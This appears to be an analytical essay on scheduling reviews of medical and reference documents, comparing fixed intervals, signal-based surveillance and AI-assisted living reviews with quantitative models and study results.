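The cost formula treats each document separately, as if the publisher could always pay for another review. A search engine's crawler can make only a limited number of visits to the pages it copies, and Cho and Garcia-Molina found that it can be best to visit the fastest-changing pages least. In their example, five pages change on average one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day in total. They worked out how best to divide the visits to keep as many copies current as possible, and how best to divide them to keep the copies' average age low. A copy's age is the time since the page changed, or zero if the copy is current.

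| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day for the most current copies | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Visits per day for the lowest average age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

When the crawler can't visit every page often enough, it keeps the most copies current by never visiting the page that changes five times a day. A visit makes a copy current only until the page next changes, which happens after about five hours for that page and after a full day for the page that changes least often.

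By Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula, visiting all five pages equally often keeps 36.5% of the copies current on average, almost as many as the best allocation, which keeps 37.4%. Visiting pages in proportion to how often they change keeps only 31.7%. Cho and Garcia-Molina also prove that equal visits beat proportional ones whatever the mix of rates, which supports giving every document the same interval. Their model assumes that each page changes at a constant rate. To test this, they visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes fitted the assumption well.

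In this model, the best number of visits rises with a page's rate of change until the page changes about 1.8 times between visits, then falls. Medical documents rarely reach that point. A review with the Ottawa rate and a two-year interval changes about 0.25 times between checks, and a COVID-19 recommendation would reach 1.8 only if its reviews were more than three years apart. Medical documents that change faster should therefore usually get more reviews.

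For safety guidance, dropping the fastest-changing documents is usually a mistake. The five-page example drops the fastest page, but it treats every outdated page as equally bad. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, weighted pages by importance and found that a crawler should drop a page only if its importance divided by its rate of change falls below a threshold, which depends on the number of visits available and on the other pages. In the five-page example, the fastest page only just misses the threshold, so it would get some visits if it were 10% more important than the others. If it were ten times as important, it would get about 4.5 of the five daily visits, and three of the other pages would get none. A warning about a dangerous drug can easily be ten times as important as the other documents in a library.

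The best review schedule also depends on how the model measures harm. If the goal is to keep the most copies current, a copy that is a minute out of date counts the same as one that is a year out of date. If harm grows with the time since the change, minimizing average age is a better goal, and the page that changes fastest then gets the most visits. Harm probably grows this way for safety guidance, because a text that has missed several changes is usually further from the truth than a text that has missed one. The model also leaves out an option for documents that publishers can't keep up with. They can withdraw them or mark them as no longer maintained, which is safer than leaving them online without reviews.

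### One interval for every document

The main objection to fixed dates is that documents go out of date at very different speeds, so any single interval is too long for some and needlessly short for others. With a review every two years, a document with the COVID-19 rate is out of date 40% of the time. At the rate of 0.02, only about 4% of two-yearly checks would find a changed conclusion. Search engines have the same problem, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling goes to pages that have not changed. A check that finds no change is still useful because it gives the document a new search date, but it takes time reviewers could have spent on a document that needed changing.

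Supporters of fixed dates can reply that the interval should depend on the document's rate of change and on what is at stake. The square-root formula gives these intervals:

| Rate per year | A year out of date costs 10 reviews | A year out of date costs 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.2 years | 1 year |
| 0.126 | 15 months | 5 months |
| 0.56 | 7 months | 10 weeks |

The fastest rate in the table is 28 times the slowest, but the best review intervals differ only about fivefold. A publisher could therefore sort its documents into a few broad classes and still come close to the best schedule. The Ottawa reviews on cardiovascular topics, for example, reached a signal at 2.70 times the rate of the others. If a publisher checked the others every three years, it should check the cardiovascular ones about every 22 months.

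The interval can also vary within a document. NHMRC, Australia's national medical research council, favours giving each recommendation in a guideline its own review date, from less than a year to five years away, because recommendations need updating at different times. This approach would have suited NICE's COVID-19 guidelines. Their drug recommendations lasted less than half as long as those on other treatments, so by the formula the drug recommendations needed reviews about one and a half times as often.

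This reply works better for groups of documents than for single ones, because a publisher can measure how fast a group has gone out of date but can't tell which document will be next. The June summary would have been in the slowest group. One change in 167 years is a rate of about 0.006 a year. Even if a year out of date cost as much as ten reviews, the formula would have set the next check of the Riemann line almost six years after the search, but the proof came in less than six months.

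## The case for reviewing when a signal appears

Under signal-based review, a publisher leaves a document alone until something observable suggests that it needs a new review. An editor watching for news about the Riemann hypothesis would have reopened the June summary on 20 November, instead of almost six years after its search.

The argument for waiting for a signal is that effort then goes where something has changed. At the Ottawa rate, about 78% of checks made two years after the last one would find no new signal. Researchers rated 24 US reviews for urgency and judged most of them a low priority, so a publisher who updated them all in order of age would have spent most of the budget on reviews that could wait.

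The Drug Effectiveness Review Project, which compares medicines for US state health programmes, switched in 2006 from compulsory yearly updates to updating when a signal appeared. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* cites a study of 69 later decisions on 41 of the project's reviews. Each new relevant trial raised the odds of an update by 6%, while a new drug multiplied them by 5.71, about as much as 30 new trials would. The officials responsible had to decide whether to pay for each new drug, so they cared about different signals than a doctor might.

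### What counts as a signal

New evidence is the most familiar signal. Doctors used to give steroids to patients with serious head injuries to reduce brain swelling. According to *Using systematic literature surveillance*, a Cochrane review of 19 trials with 2,295 patients could not rule out either a moderate benefit or moderate harm. A later trial of 10,008 patients found that steroids significantly increased deaths within two weeks. An editor can detect this kind of signal by searching for new trials, comparing their size with the largest earlier one, and recalculating the pooled result to see how much the effect has changed. Editors can also get advance warning of results from trial registries, where researchers record their trials and when they finish.

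The number of new studies is a poor guide to whether a review needs updating. In the US surveillance project, several reviews had many new studies but stayed at low priority because the studies were small and agreed with the old conclusions. A single trial comparing surgery with observation for prostate cancer made updating another review urgent.

New evidence of harm often reaches editors through a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its British counterpart and Health Canada all publish safety alerts, which a program can match against the drugs and devices named in a document. One US review covered epoetin and darbepoetin, drugs for anaemia in cancer patients. By the time it was updated, safety concerns had led to substantial changes in the drugs' boxed warnings, the FDA's strongest kind. Such alerts are easy to monitor but seldom decisive. The surveillance project found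 relevant alerts for nine of its 24 reviews, and they changed the priority of only one.

Manufacturers and regulators also take products off the market, and sometimes the products return. In 2009 researchers advised deleting a conclusion about three endoscopic procedures for acid reflux because they were no longer on sale, but one was still in use and another later came back. An editor who responds to a withdrawal should therefore mark the text and keep it, so that nobody has to write it again if the product returns.

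A journal may retract a paper after a summary has relied on it. If the data were fabricated, the summary was wrong from the start, although nobody could have known from the paper itself. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) advises finding out why the journal retracted the study and, if the cause was fabrication, removing it from the analysis and deciding whether to remove the same author's other work too. Software can find retractions by comparing reference lists with records of retracted papers. Cochrane's *Author Digest, June 2026* (2026) announced automated flagging of this kind, a process for handling retractions after a review is published, and a framework for judging how much each one matters.

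It is easier to detect that an official body has replaced a source, provided the editor has recorded which edition the document cites. A program, or an AI judge that checks whether a cited source is still in force, can compare that edition with the current one. But a new edition rarely changes everything. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, extracted 1,709 revised recommendations from successive editions of medical guidelines. About a third were additions, and the rest included changes to doses, thresholds, eligible patients and the strength of the advice. An editor therefore has to compare the editions line by line.

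One of a document's premises can also be refuted without any new work on the document's own subject. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. The refutation also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis. Many results on the difficulty of other problems had assumed one of the two hypotheses and lost that support, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

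One of these results concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no algorithm can compute it much faster than the standard quadratic-time method unless the strong hypothesis is false. Their theorem still holds because it is conditional on the hypothesis. But a textbook's claim that edit distance needs quadratic time is now unsupported, even though the refutation does not provide a faster algorithm. An editor who searched for new papers on edit distance that day would have had no reason to change the claim. To catch this kind of signal, the editor has to list each document's assumptions when publishing it and, when an assumption fails, look up every document that depends on it.

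### Searching for new evidence

Rerunning a review's full search takes a lot of work, as the Spanish researchers found. Margaret Sampson, who worked on the Ottawa study, looked for lighter methods. Sampson (2009), in *Updating Searches for Systematic Reviews*, compared five:

- a search on the review's subject, limited to randomised trials in a short list of major clinical journals
- the same subject search with PubMed's Clinical Query filter, which selects studies likely to be sound; PubMed is the main public index of medical papers
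- PubMed's "related articles" function, starting from the three newest and three largest trials in the original review
- a support vector machine, a program that learns from examples to separate relevant papers from irrelevant ones
- a search for newer trials that cite the review

The related-articles search found the largest share of the relevant trials. The Clinical Query search also did well but returned many irrelevant records. A search limited to major journals missed more trials, although it found many of the large ones. Few new trials cited the review they affected, so an editor can't rely on citation alerts alone.

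In *Surveillance search techniques identified the need to update systematic reviews* (2008), the best combination of searches, related-articles with Clinical Query, found every relevant new record for 68 of 77 reviews. A person had to screen a median of 71 records per review, perhaps an hour or two of work, but more than 161 for a quarter of reviews. The researchers could count a record as relevant only if at least one of the five searches had found it, so the true number of reviews with no missed records may be lower than 68.

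### Grading each conclusion

Someone has to decide whether newly found studies matter. To do this, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) combined a method from the Ottawa team with one from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Staff assessed each review six months after its release, then every six months until they rated it a high priority for updating.

For each assessment, staff first reran the original search in five general medical journals and about five specialist ones, starting six months before the original search ended to catch studies that had been slow to appear. One reviewer picked out the relevant studies, and staff checked them for the Ottawa signals. They also asked experts, including some who had not worked on the review, whether each of its conclusions still held. After adding any safety alerts, they graded every conclusion and used the grades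 to judge the review's overall priority. One outdated conclusion could be enough for a "high" priority if it might lead to harm.

Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, tested whether the grades predicted real changes. RAND researchers had graded 11 reviews in 2009 with an almost identical method. AHRQ then paid for full updates of nine of them, including two with low priority, which made it possible to check for missed changes as well as false alarms. Of the 149 conclusions in the nine original reviews, 127 had a match in the updates.

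| Grade in 2009 | Reason for the grade | Conclusions | Grade fully confirmed by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | No new evidence or only supporting evidence, and all experts who replied agreed | 85 | 83 |
| Possibly out of date | Some new evidence, or doubts from a minority of experts | 27 | 11 |
| Probably out of date | Substantial new evidence, or doubts from a majority of experts | 7 | 7 |
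| Out of date | Clear even from a limited search, such as the withdrawal of a drug | 8 | 4 |

The method seldom missed a change. Only one conclusion graded "still valid" was clearly outdated. It stated that drugs and surgery worked about equally well for acid reflux, but the update favoured surgery, partly because of a study that appeared after the search for the 2009 assessment had ended. False alarms were more common. Of the 42 conclusions with one of the three warning grades, 22 changed substantially. Most of the others were graded "possibly out of date", which one expert's doubts could trigger.

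For seven of the nine reviews, the predicted priority matched the priority judged from the update. The paper reports a kappa of 0.74, which corresponds to giving half credit for near misses; without that credit, kappa is 0.65. The sample is small, and the same research centre made both sets of judgements and knew its own predictions, which may have inflated the agreement.

The method used in the later AHRQ project depended heavily on experts. A median of 35% of them replied in the first round, and a median of 71% in the second, when staff contacted only those who had replied before. Staff could not replace the experts with a simple threshold, because neither the time since the original search nor the number of new studies reliably identified urgent reviews. Among ten reviews assessed again after about six months, 8 of 265 conclusions had moved to a worse grade, or roughly 6% a year. The project's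 researchers concluded that a yearly assessment would be more efficient.

### Deciding whether an update is worthwhile

A signal shows that something relevant has changed, but updating may still not be worth the work. The checklist by Garner and colleagues, published in the medical journal BMJ, starts with whether anyone still needs the answer. After a 2001 Cochrane review, the World Health Organization recommended a new rehydration formula for children with diarrhoea, and countries came to accept it. That question is no longer current, so new trials would not justify an update. If the question is still current, the editor checks whether people use the review and whether its methods were sound. A badly conducted review needs replacing with a new one.

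The editor then looks for new studies, new information about old studies and better methods. For example, an update of a review on iron supplements and malaria graded the certainty of the evidence. The earlier version reported only that it had detected no significant difference, while the update could state with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

The last step is to judge whether an update would change the review's findings or its credibility. A trial with two million children confirmed a review's conclusion that mass deworming had little or no effect. Confirming evidence would not usually be a signal under the Ottawa tests, but Cochrane updated the review because readers would have distrusted one that left out such a large trial. The checklist can therefore identify credibility problems that statistical tests miss. It also relies on judgement, so two editors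 could disagree about the same review. Its panel considered statistical tools for predicting changed conclusions but noted that few outside teams had tested them, and it found mechanical rules unworkable.

### Whether updates follow signals

Signals are useful only if someone acts on them. Bashir and colleagues compared 15 Cochrane reviews that had a relevant new trial within a year of publication with 156 that did not. Authors updated the first group after a median of 25.3 months and the second after 34.4 months. The difference was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and 15 reviews are too few to be sure of it. Even if the difference is real, half of the reviews with an early signal went more than two years without an update. The difference was even less certain when the signal was a trial's completion instead of its publication (26.0 months against 32.4).

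*Next Generation Evidence* estimates that 1.7 to 3.0 years pass between the publication of a trial and the guideline update that uses it. Part of this delay comes from slow manual assessment of evidence, and detecting new evidence earlier would not remove that part.

Some publishers now commit to acting on signals. When monitoring turns up something relevant, NICE may reword a recommendation or start a full surveillance review. Its guidance on using AI to analyse heart ultrasound scans, last reviewed on 19 May 2026, has no next review date, but NICE will review it if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. This saves work if monitoring is reliable, but a reader in 2029 won't be able to tell from the missing date whether NICE has kept checking for new evidence.

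Publishers can reduce this uncertainty by writing down their triggers in advance. *Tracking the Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Implementation Science*, the plan for a living review on how AI helps put research into practice, calls for a full revision after any of several events, including a rise of more than 20% in included records, a major AI breakthrough, and new regulation. The 20% threshold is easy to check, but the AHRQ results suggest that the number of new studies is a weak guide to whether conclusions have changed. Written triggers are still unusual. *Living Systematic Reviews (LSRs) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* examined 14 guidance documents for review authors and found that only two described a way to trigger updates other than at fixed intervals.

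### Language models as monitors

Language models could make surveillance much cheaper, since they can read far more abstracts than a human team. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* compared a standard Cochrane search filter for randomised trials with a GPT model that read the title and abstract of every article. The filter missed one trial and let through many irrelevant articles, while the model missed none and let through few. But judging whether a trial changes a conclusion is harder than recognising that an article reports one, and there is little research on it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* found only three studies of AI in continuously updated guidelines, two of which covered searching for new evidence.

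*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Peter May, 2026) is the most direct test of the harder task. In August 2025, researchers gave two models with web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2021 German-language guideline on a group of rare blood cancers and asked them to propose an update. The official revision, whose drafts had stayed confidential, appeared that October with 30 substantive changes. With partial matches counted as half, the OpenAI model predicted 40% of the changes and Gemini 36.7%.

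Both models found major new trial results and most or all of the changes to disease classification, but neither predicted any of the four radiotherapy changes. They also proposed changes that the committee did not make. Some drafts presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment in Germany, and the OpenAI model cited 12 studies that did not exist. A publisher that used these drafts without checking them would have introduced new errors while correcting old ones.

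These results understate what models can do now, because both systems are more than a year old. The test was also harder than ordinary surveillance, which only has to draw an editor's attention to the right recommendation. Each model had to reproduce four years of committee decisions in one attempt, and a committee may reasonably decline to act on evidence that a model was right to notice. *DeepEvidence* (2026) includes a test closer to surveillance, in which a model has to name the new studies that belong in an updated Cochrane review. But the test uses only reviews whose conclusions changed, so it can't show how many false alarms a model would raise for the large majority whose conclusions stay the same.

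A model can recognise that a recommendation has changed and still fail to apply the change fully. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then had another model score the answers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully applied only 77.9%. Some of its other answers left out a condition or kept part of the old advice. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a smaller model and found that 144 applied the change incompletely, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. An editor who uses a model to revise a document after a signal should therefore compare the new text with the source, even when the model has correctly identified what changed.

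### Signals with a backstop

In practice, most surveillance also runs on a calendar. AHRQ staff searched every six months and used signals only to decide which reviews needed an update, which takes more work. Fixed dates and signals therefore complement each other, since signals reveal many changes early and scheduled reviews catch those the signals miss.

Suppose that signals catch a share s of changes promptly. The changes left for scheduled reviews then happen at a rate of r(1 − s) instead of r, and the square-root rule gives a best interval of

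T = √(2c / (r(1 − s)L))

where c is again the cost of a review and L the cost of a year out of date. If signals catch three quarters of changes, the remaining rate is a quarter of the original, and the interval doubles. The table uses the Ottawa rate of 0.126 a year.

| Share of changes caught by signals | A year out of date costs 10 reviews | A year out of date costs 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 5 months |
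| Half | 21 months | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Nine tenths | 4 years | 15 months |

If signals catch three quarters of changes and a year out of date costs as much as 100 reviews, the publisher makes half as many scheduled reviews, and the document is out of date about 1.3% of the time instead of 2.5%. The combined cost of scheduled reviews and outdated text falls from the equivalent of about five reviews a year to 2.5. Monitoring pays for itself if its cost, including the reviews that signals trigger, is no more than this saving. If half of all alarms are false, as in the RAND test, signals would trigger about 0.19 reviews a year, so false alarms add little to the cost at this rate of change.

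The calculation assumes that editors act on signals at once. Monitoring shortens the average wait only if its own delay is less than half the review interval. With a yearly surveillance round that takes three months, the average wait would be about nine months, which is much shorter than under a five-year review schedule but longer than under a yearly one. Documents that need frequent checks need automatic alerts, such as drug safety or retraction alerts.

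The share of changes that signals catch is also uncertain. The RAND test suggests that it can exceed nine tenths, but that was one small study in which experts read every conclusion. In the Google researchers' data, fewer than half of web page changes came with a signal. The missed changes are also unlikely to be random. A monitor that searches only for new trials, for example, will never detect that a premise from another field no longer holds. Backstop reviews should therefore repeat the monitor's search and also check what it doesn't cover, including the document's assumptions and whether its question still matters.

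### When the newest official statement is disputed

An official replacement is usually the clearest signal, but sometimes the newer statement isn't better supported. In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for all newborns, and left the choice to parents and their doctor if the mother had tested negative for the virus. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, continued to recommend the vaccine for every newborn. The two had also disagreed about COVID-19 vaccines for young children earlier in 2025. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against, and the Academy published a fuller schedule of its own.

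The dispute over hepatitis B was mainly about how to weigh familiar facts. Supporters of the change stressed that a baby whose mother has tested negative is at low risk. Paediatricians replied that tests and records miss some infected mothers, that babies can catch the virus from other people, and that about nine in ten infected newborns develop a lifelong infection. No large new trial had overturned the old advice, but the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines had changed. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all 17 of its members and appointed new ones.

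The CDC's new schedule superseded its old one, but that alone did not make the old advice out of date. A program that always replaces older advice with the latest official statement would treat all superseded advice as out of date. Zeng and colleagues' test has the same limitation because it treats the newest edition of a guideline as the correct answer.

The Ottawa criteria suggest a more careful rule. Shojania and colleagues had a separate category for a new pooled analysis that contradicted the old review despite covering effectively the same period of research, and they counted it as a major change, not a potentially invalidating one. An editor could treat a new official statement the same way when it reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence. The statement should always prompt a review, but the editor should not replace the advice until the review has established what the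 statement is based on.

If the evidence has not changed, the document should keep the better-supported advice and report the change in the official recommendation beside it, with the date and each side's reasons. Readers need both, because an official recommendation can affect insurance cover and school rules whatever its scientific merits. The editor should also schedule the next check early, since a disputed policy may change again before any new trial appears.

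## The case for continuous updating by AI

Fixed dates and signals both limit the time reviewers spend on updates. If an AI system can update a review in minutes, waiting for a date or a signal makes little sense. The system could repeat the search every month, read anything new and correct the text straight away. At the Ottawa rate, a review on a monthly schedule is out of date about 0.5% of the time, compared with 12% on a two-year schedule. An editor who repeated the June summary's search on the first of each month would have found the Riemann proof on 1 December, 11 days after its release.

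Signal-based review also requires guessing whether a full update is worth the work. If a full update takes little work, the editor can run it and look at the new result. This also catches gradual changes, as when several small trials together shift a pooled result although none would have been a signal alone.

### How a living review works

Medical researchers already keep living reviews current in this way, though largely by hand. According to Cochrane's *Living systematic reviews*, reviewers search for new evidence about once a month and add anything important immediately. The approach suits questions that matter for decisions, where existing evidence leaves the answer uncertain and new studies are likely to change it.

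Living reviews have separate rules for searching and rewriting. In Cochrane's training module on living reviews, Rebecca Hodder, a researcher in Australia, asks authors to set a minimum search frequency, decide when to screen the results and define what triggers an update. They also have to plan how to tell readers about the review's status between updates. One Cochrane team searched every month for two years and published three full updates in that time.

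A living review also needs a rule for stopping, so that updates don't end without readers being told. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*, planned monthly searches for a year, ending in April 2026. They would then retire the living version if the evidence had become conclusive, the question no longer mattered for decisions, no new eligible studies had appeared during the year, or the money had run out.

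Their own review shows that frequent searching does not guarantee fast publication. Its first version covers studies published up to 2 April 2025 but came out on 27 January 2026, so the search was nearly ten months old. That is longer than the 8.0 months Beller and colleagues found for ordinary reviews.

On 10 November 2026 Cochrane announced the first chapter devoted to living reviews in its handbook, the standard manual for writing systematic reviews. Cochrane had issued some guidance before, and the handbook had a single chapter on several ways of handling evidence as it accumulates. The new Chapter 21 explains what defines a living review, when the approach is appropriate and which methods to use.

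### Twelve reviews in two days

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) describes otto-SR, a system that uses language models to cover a review from the first search to the analysis. According to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a user uploads the list of citations that a search has found, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers from PDF into structured text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and full papers for relevance, and OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the data. The system can run on its own or with people checking its work.

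The developers compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. The screening test used 32,357 citations from five reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews.

| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

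The human reviewers missed nearly one relevant study in five, and otto-SR missed about one in thirty. The human results are not far from other estimates. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

An accuracy of 93.1% still leaves many errors in a whole review. The studies in the test had about nine data points each, so if errors were independent, about half of the studies would have at least one, compared with 87% for the human reviewers. Errors probably cluster in badly reported studies, so the true shares should be lower, but an editor would still want someone to check the numbers behind a main conclusion.

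The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, which involved 146,276 citations. In May 2026 Cao reported that this took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by conventional methods. That averages four hours and about 12,000 citations per review. At that pace, otto-SR would process 200 new citations from a monthly search in about four minutes.

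Across the 12 reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had included 64. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. According to the project's website, the original authors probably missed a median of two studies per review, so some of the other additions may be newer studies.

With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. The website's description of these as changed "conclusions" is probably too strong. In French and colleagues' data, only four of 11 changes in statistical significance came with a new conclusion, so perhaps one of these three would change a review's advice.

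People checked more of the work than readers might infer from the two-day figure. In the latest version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the screening and extraction results behind the three changes. The abstract of that version no longer mentions two days, so it is unclear how much time the checks add. The checks were probably necessary, because if otto-SR's specificity of 97.9% held for all 146,276 citations, about 3,000 irrelevant ones would have passed the screen, or 27 for every eligible study.

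That version also covers the assessment of bias, the risk that a study's design distorted its result. Across 345 studies, otto-SR's agreement with the reference judgements was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The models in the 2025 pipeline are now well behind the best available, so a system built today should make fewer errors. However, as of 2026 the University of British Columbia's wiki still lists otto-SR as unreleased, so other publishers can't yet adopt it.

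### Which steps AI tools cover

Most other tools handle only part of the process. Song, Lian and colleagues found 24 studies that used AI or partly automated tools in living evidence, with 34 tools between them. Some tools served more than one phase:

| Phase | Tools |
|---|---|
| Searching and selecting studies | 18 |
| Extracting data and assessing bias | 20 |
| Analysing the results | 10 |
| Updating the published text | 1 |

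Across nine studies, the tools found an average of about 96% of the relevant material (recall). Precision, the share of what a tool keeps that is relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a person has to read 500 records to find one relevant study. Only two studies measured time saved. In one, the tool cut screening time per abstract by 45.9%, and in the other it saved between 2 and 13 hours.

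Language models do well at screening in living reviews. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a model kept every study that ended up in the review and cut the screening work for updates by about 80%. The same researchers found extraction harder, because studies are complex and report results in many formats. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that models usually extracted data correctly but all left out key information. Customised prompts raised recall by up to 15%. Omissions are a particular problem because an editor can check a number on the page against its source but may not notice that one is missing.

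Only one tool, RobotReviewer LIVE, updated the published text, and it also covered the other three phases. The search behind this count ended in April 2025, so it missed newer language models, which can easily draft a revised paragraph. But the last phase also requires someone to approve the new text. If AI shortens only the early phases, much of the delay that Beller and colleagues measured between search and acceptance will remain.

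### How often living reviews stay alive

Living reviews have often fallen behind their schedules. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers 76 that were found by a search up to April 2021. They had a median of two published versions, counting the original, although one had 19. The typical update was slightly late, with a median gap of 1.12 times the planned period.

Of the 19 reviews that had stated a planned update interval and published at least one update, eight (42%) had gone more than three times that interval since their last version. With only 19 reviews, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 67%. None of the 76 reviews carried a retirement notice, so readers could not tell whether a review without recent updates was still current, late or abandoned.

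Most of these reviews were about COVID-19 and were new at the time of the survey, which partly explains the low number of versions. *Compliance with existing standards*, a more recent survey by Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues, measured how well living reviews followed Cochrane's standards, not how late they were. It sampled 46 reviews from a search up to June 2022. Of the 23 Cochrane reviews, ten clearly met all three of Cochrane's criteria for needing a living review, and six followed all of its guidance on methods. None of the 23 reviews from other publishers clearly met all three criteria or followed all the guidance.

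Golob and colleagues then looked at reviews published between 1 January 2025 and 9 January 2026. Four of five Cochrane reviews met the criteria, and three followed all the guidance. Only one of the five from other publishers did. Ten reviews are too few to establish a trend. Clinical guidelines had cited only ten of the 46 reviews in the main sample, which is low given the monthly searches and that the questions are supposed to be priorities for decision-makers.

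Supporters of AI updating can reply that these reviews fell behind because people had to do the work, and people, unlike software, get tired and change jobs. This reply answers delays in screening and extraction well, but it is weaker on delays in approval or the end of a project's funding, since someone still has to pay for the system and answer for what it publishes. A simple program could at least supply the missing notices by marking a review as unmaintained once its last search is, say, three times older than planned.

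### Repeated tests and false positives

Even a living review that keeps to its schedule can mislead readers if it tests the same question again and again. Suppose that a treatment has no effect and that a review tests its pooled result at the usual 0.05 threshold each time a new trial arrives. The first test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The second gives chance another opportunity, although a smaller one than a separate experiment would, because the two tests share the first trial's data. If every trial is the same size, the chance that at least one test has been significant grows as follows:

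| Tests so far | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If review authors announce a benefit the first time the result becomes significant, one useless treatment in five will look effective within the first ten tests. This risk depends on how many times new data enter the analysis, not on how often the authors search, because a monthly search that finds nothing leaves the data and the p-value unchanged.

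One remedy is a stricter threshold. With five planned tests, a threshold of about 0.016 for each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. But researchers who maintain a living review seldom know how many trials will appear. Cochrane's new Chapter 22 includes a method for this situation called ALL-IN meta-analysis (Anytime Live and Leading INterim). Researchers score each new batch of data using a rule they fix before they see the data, and the score averages no more than 1 if the treatment has no effect. They multiply the scores together as data arrive. If the treatment has no effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. However, this method usually needs more data to establish a real effect than a single test would.

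### Updates that break correct text

Each rewrite can also damage a claim that was right. The system may misread a study, drop a condition or put weaker advice in place of better. Let e be the probability that an update breaks a valid claim, and T the time between updates in years. Updates then break a claim about e/T times a year, while new evidence puts it out of date about r times a year. Even if updates repair every outdated claim, they create more errors than they remove when

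e/T > r, or T < e/r

If e is 2% and r is the Ottawa rate of 0.126, e/r is 0.16 years, or about two months. With monthly updates, the system would break the claim about 0.24 times a year to repair 0.126 changes. When reviews are very cheap, the cost formula for fixed dates can recommend an interval of about two weeks, but it assumes that reviews introduce no errors. The shortest sensible interval varies widely with both rates:

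| Chance that an update breaks a valid claim | r = 0.02 | r = 0.126 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 days | 3 days | 16 hours |
| 0.5% | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3 days |
| 2% | 1 year | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 5 years | 10 months | 2 months |

Frequent rewriting is therefore riskiest for settled subjects, where there are few errors to fix and many correct statements that a rewrite could make wrong. In its 2022 handbook, Cochrane advised authors to consider both whether an update was warranted and when it would be most beneficial.

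The rule accounts for the number of errors but not how long they last. If each monthly update repairs whatever the previous one broke, a claim is wrong because of an update only about 2% of the time. If the system instead accepts its own mistaken text, the errors build up, and after a year of monthly updates a correct claim has a 22% chance of having become wrong. An update that starts from the original studies should catch more of these errors than one that starts from the last version of the text.

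The 2% is only an illustration. The 6.9% error rate in otto-SR's extraction cannot replace it, because most errors in single data points do not change a review's conclusion. The clinically wrong answers in the study by Zeng and colleagues cannot replace it either, because the old advice in that study did need changing.

### Searching often and rewriting seldom

The best way to avoid breaking claims is to separate searching from rewriting, as living reviews already do. Searching cannot damage the text, so the system searches every month but rewrites a conclusion only when a new study meets the rule for an update. Suppose the rule catches every real change and half of the rewrites it triggers are unnecessary, roughly as in the RAND test. The system would then rewrite a conclusion about 0.25 times a year instead of 12. With e at 2%, it would break 0.005 claims a year, about a fiftieth as many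 as with monthly rewriting, and still correct outdated conclusions within weeks.

Small batches are also much easier for people to check. At a specificity of 97.9%, a monthly search with 200 new citations would let through about four irrelevant ones, which a person can reject in minutes. If a human reviewer also caught nine in ten damaging rewrites, the rate of damaging rewrites, e, would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the shortest sensible interval would fall from two months to six days.

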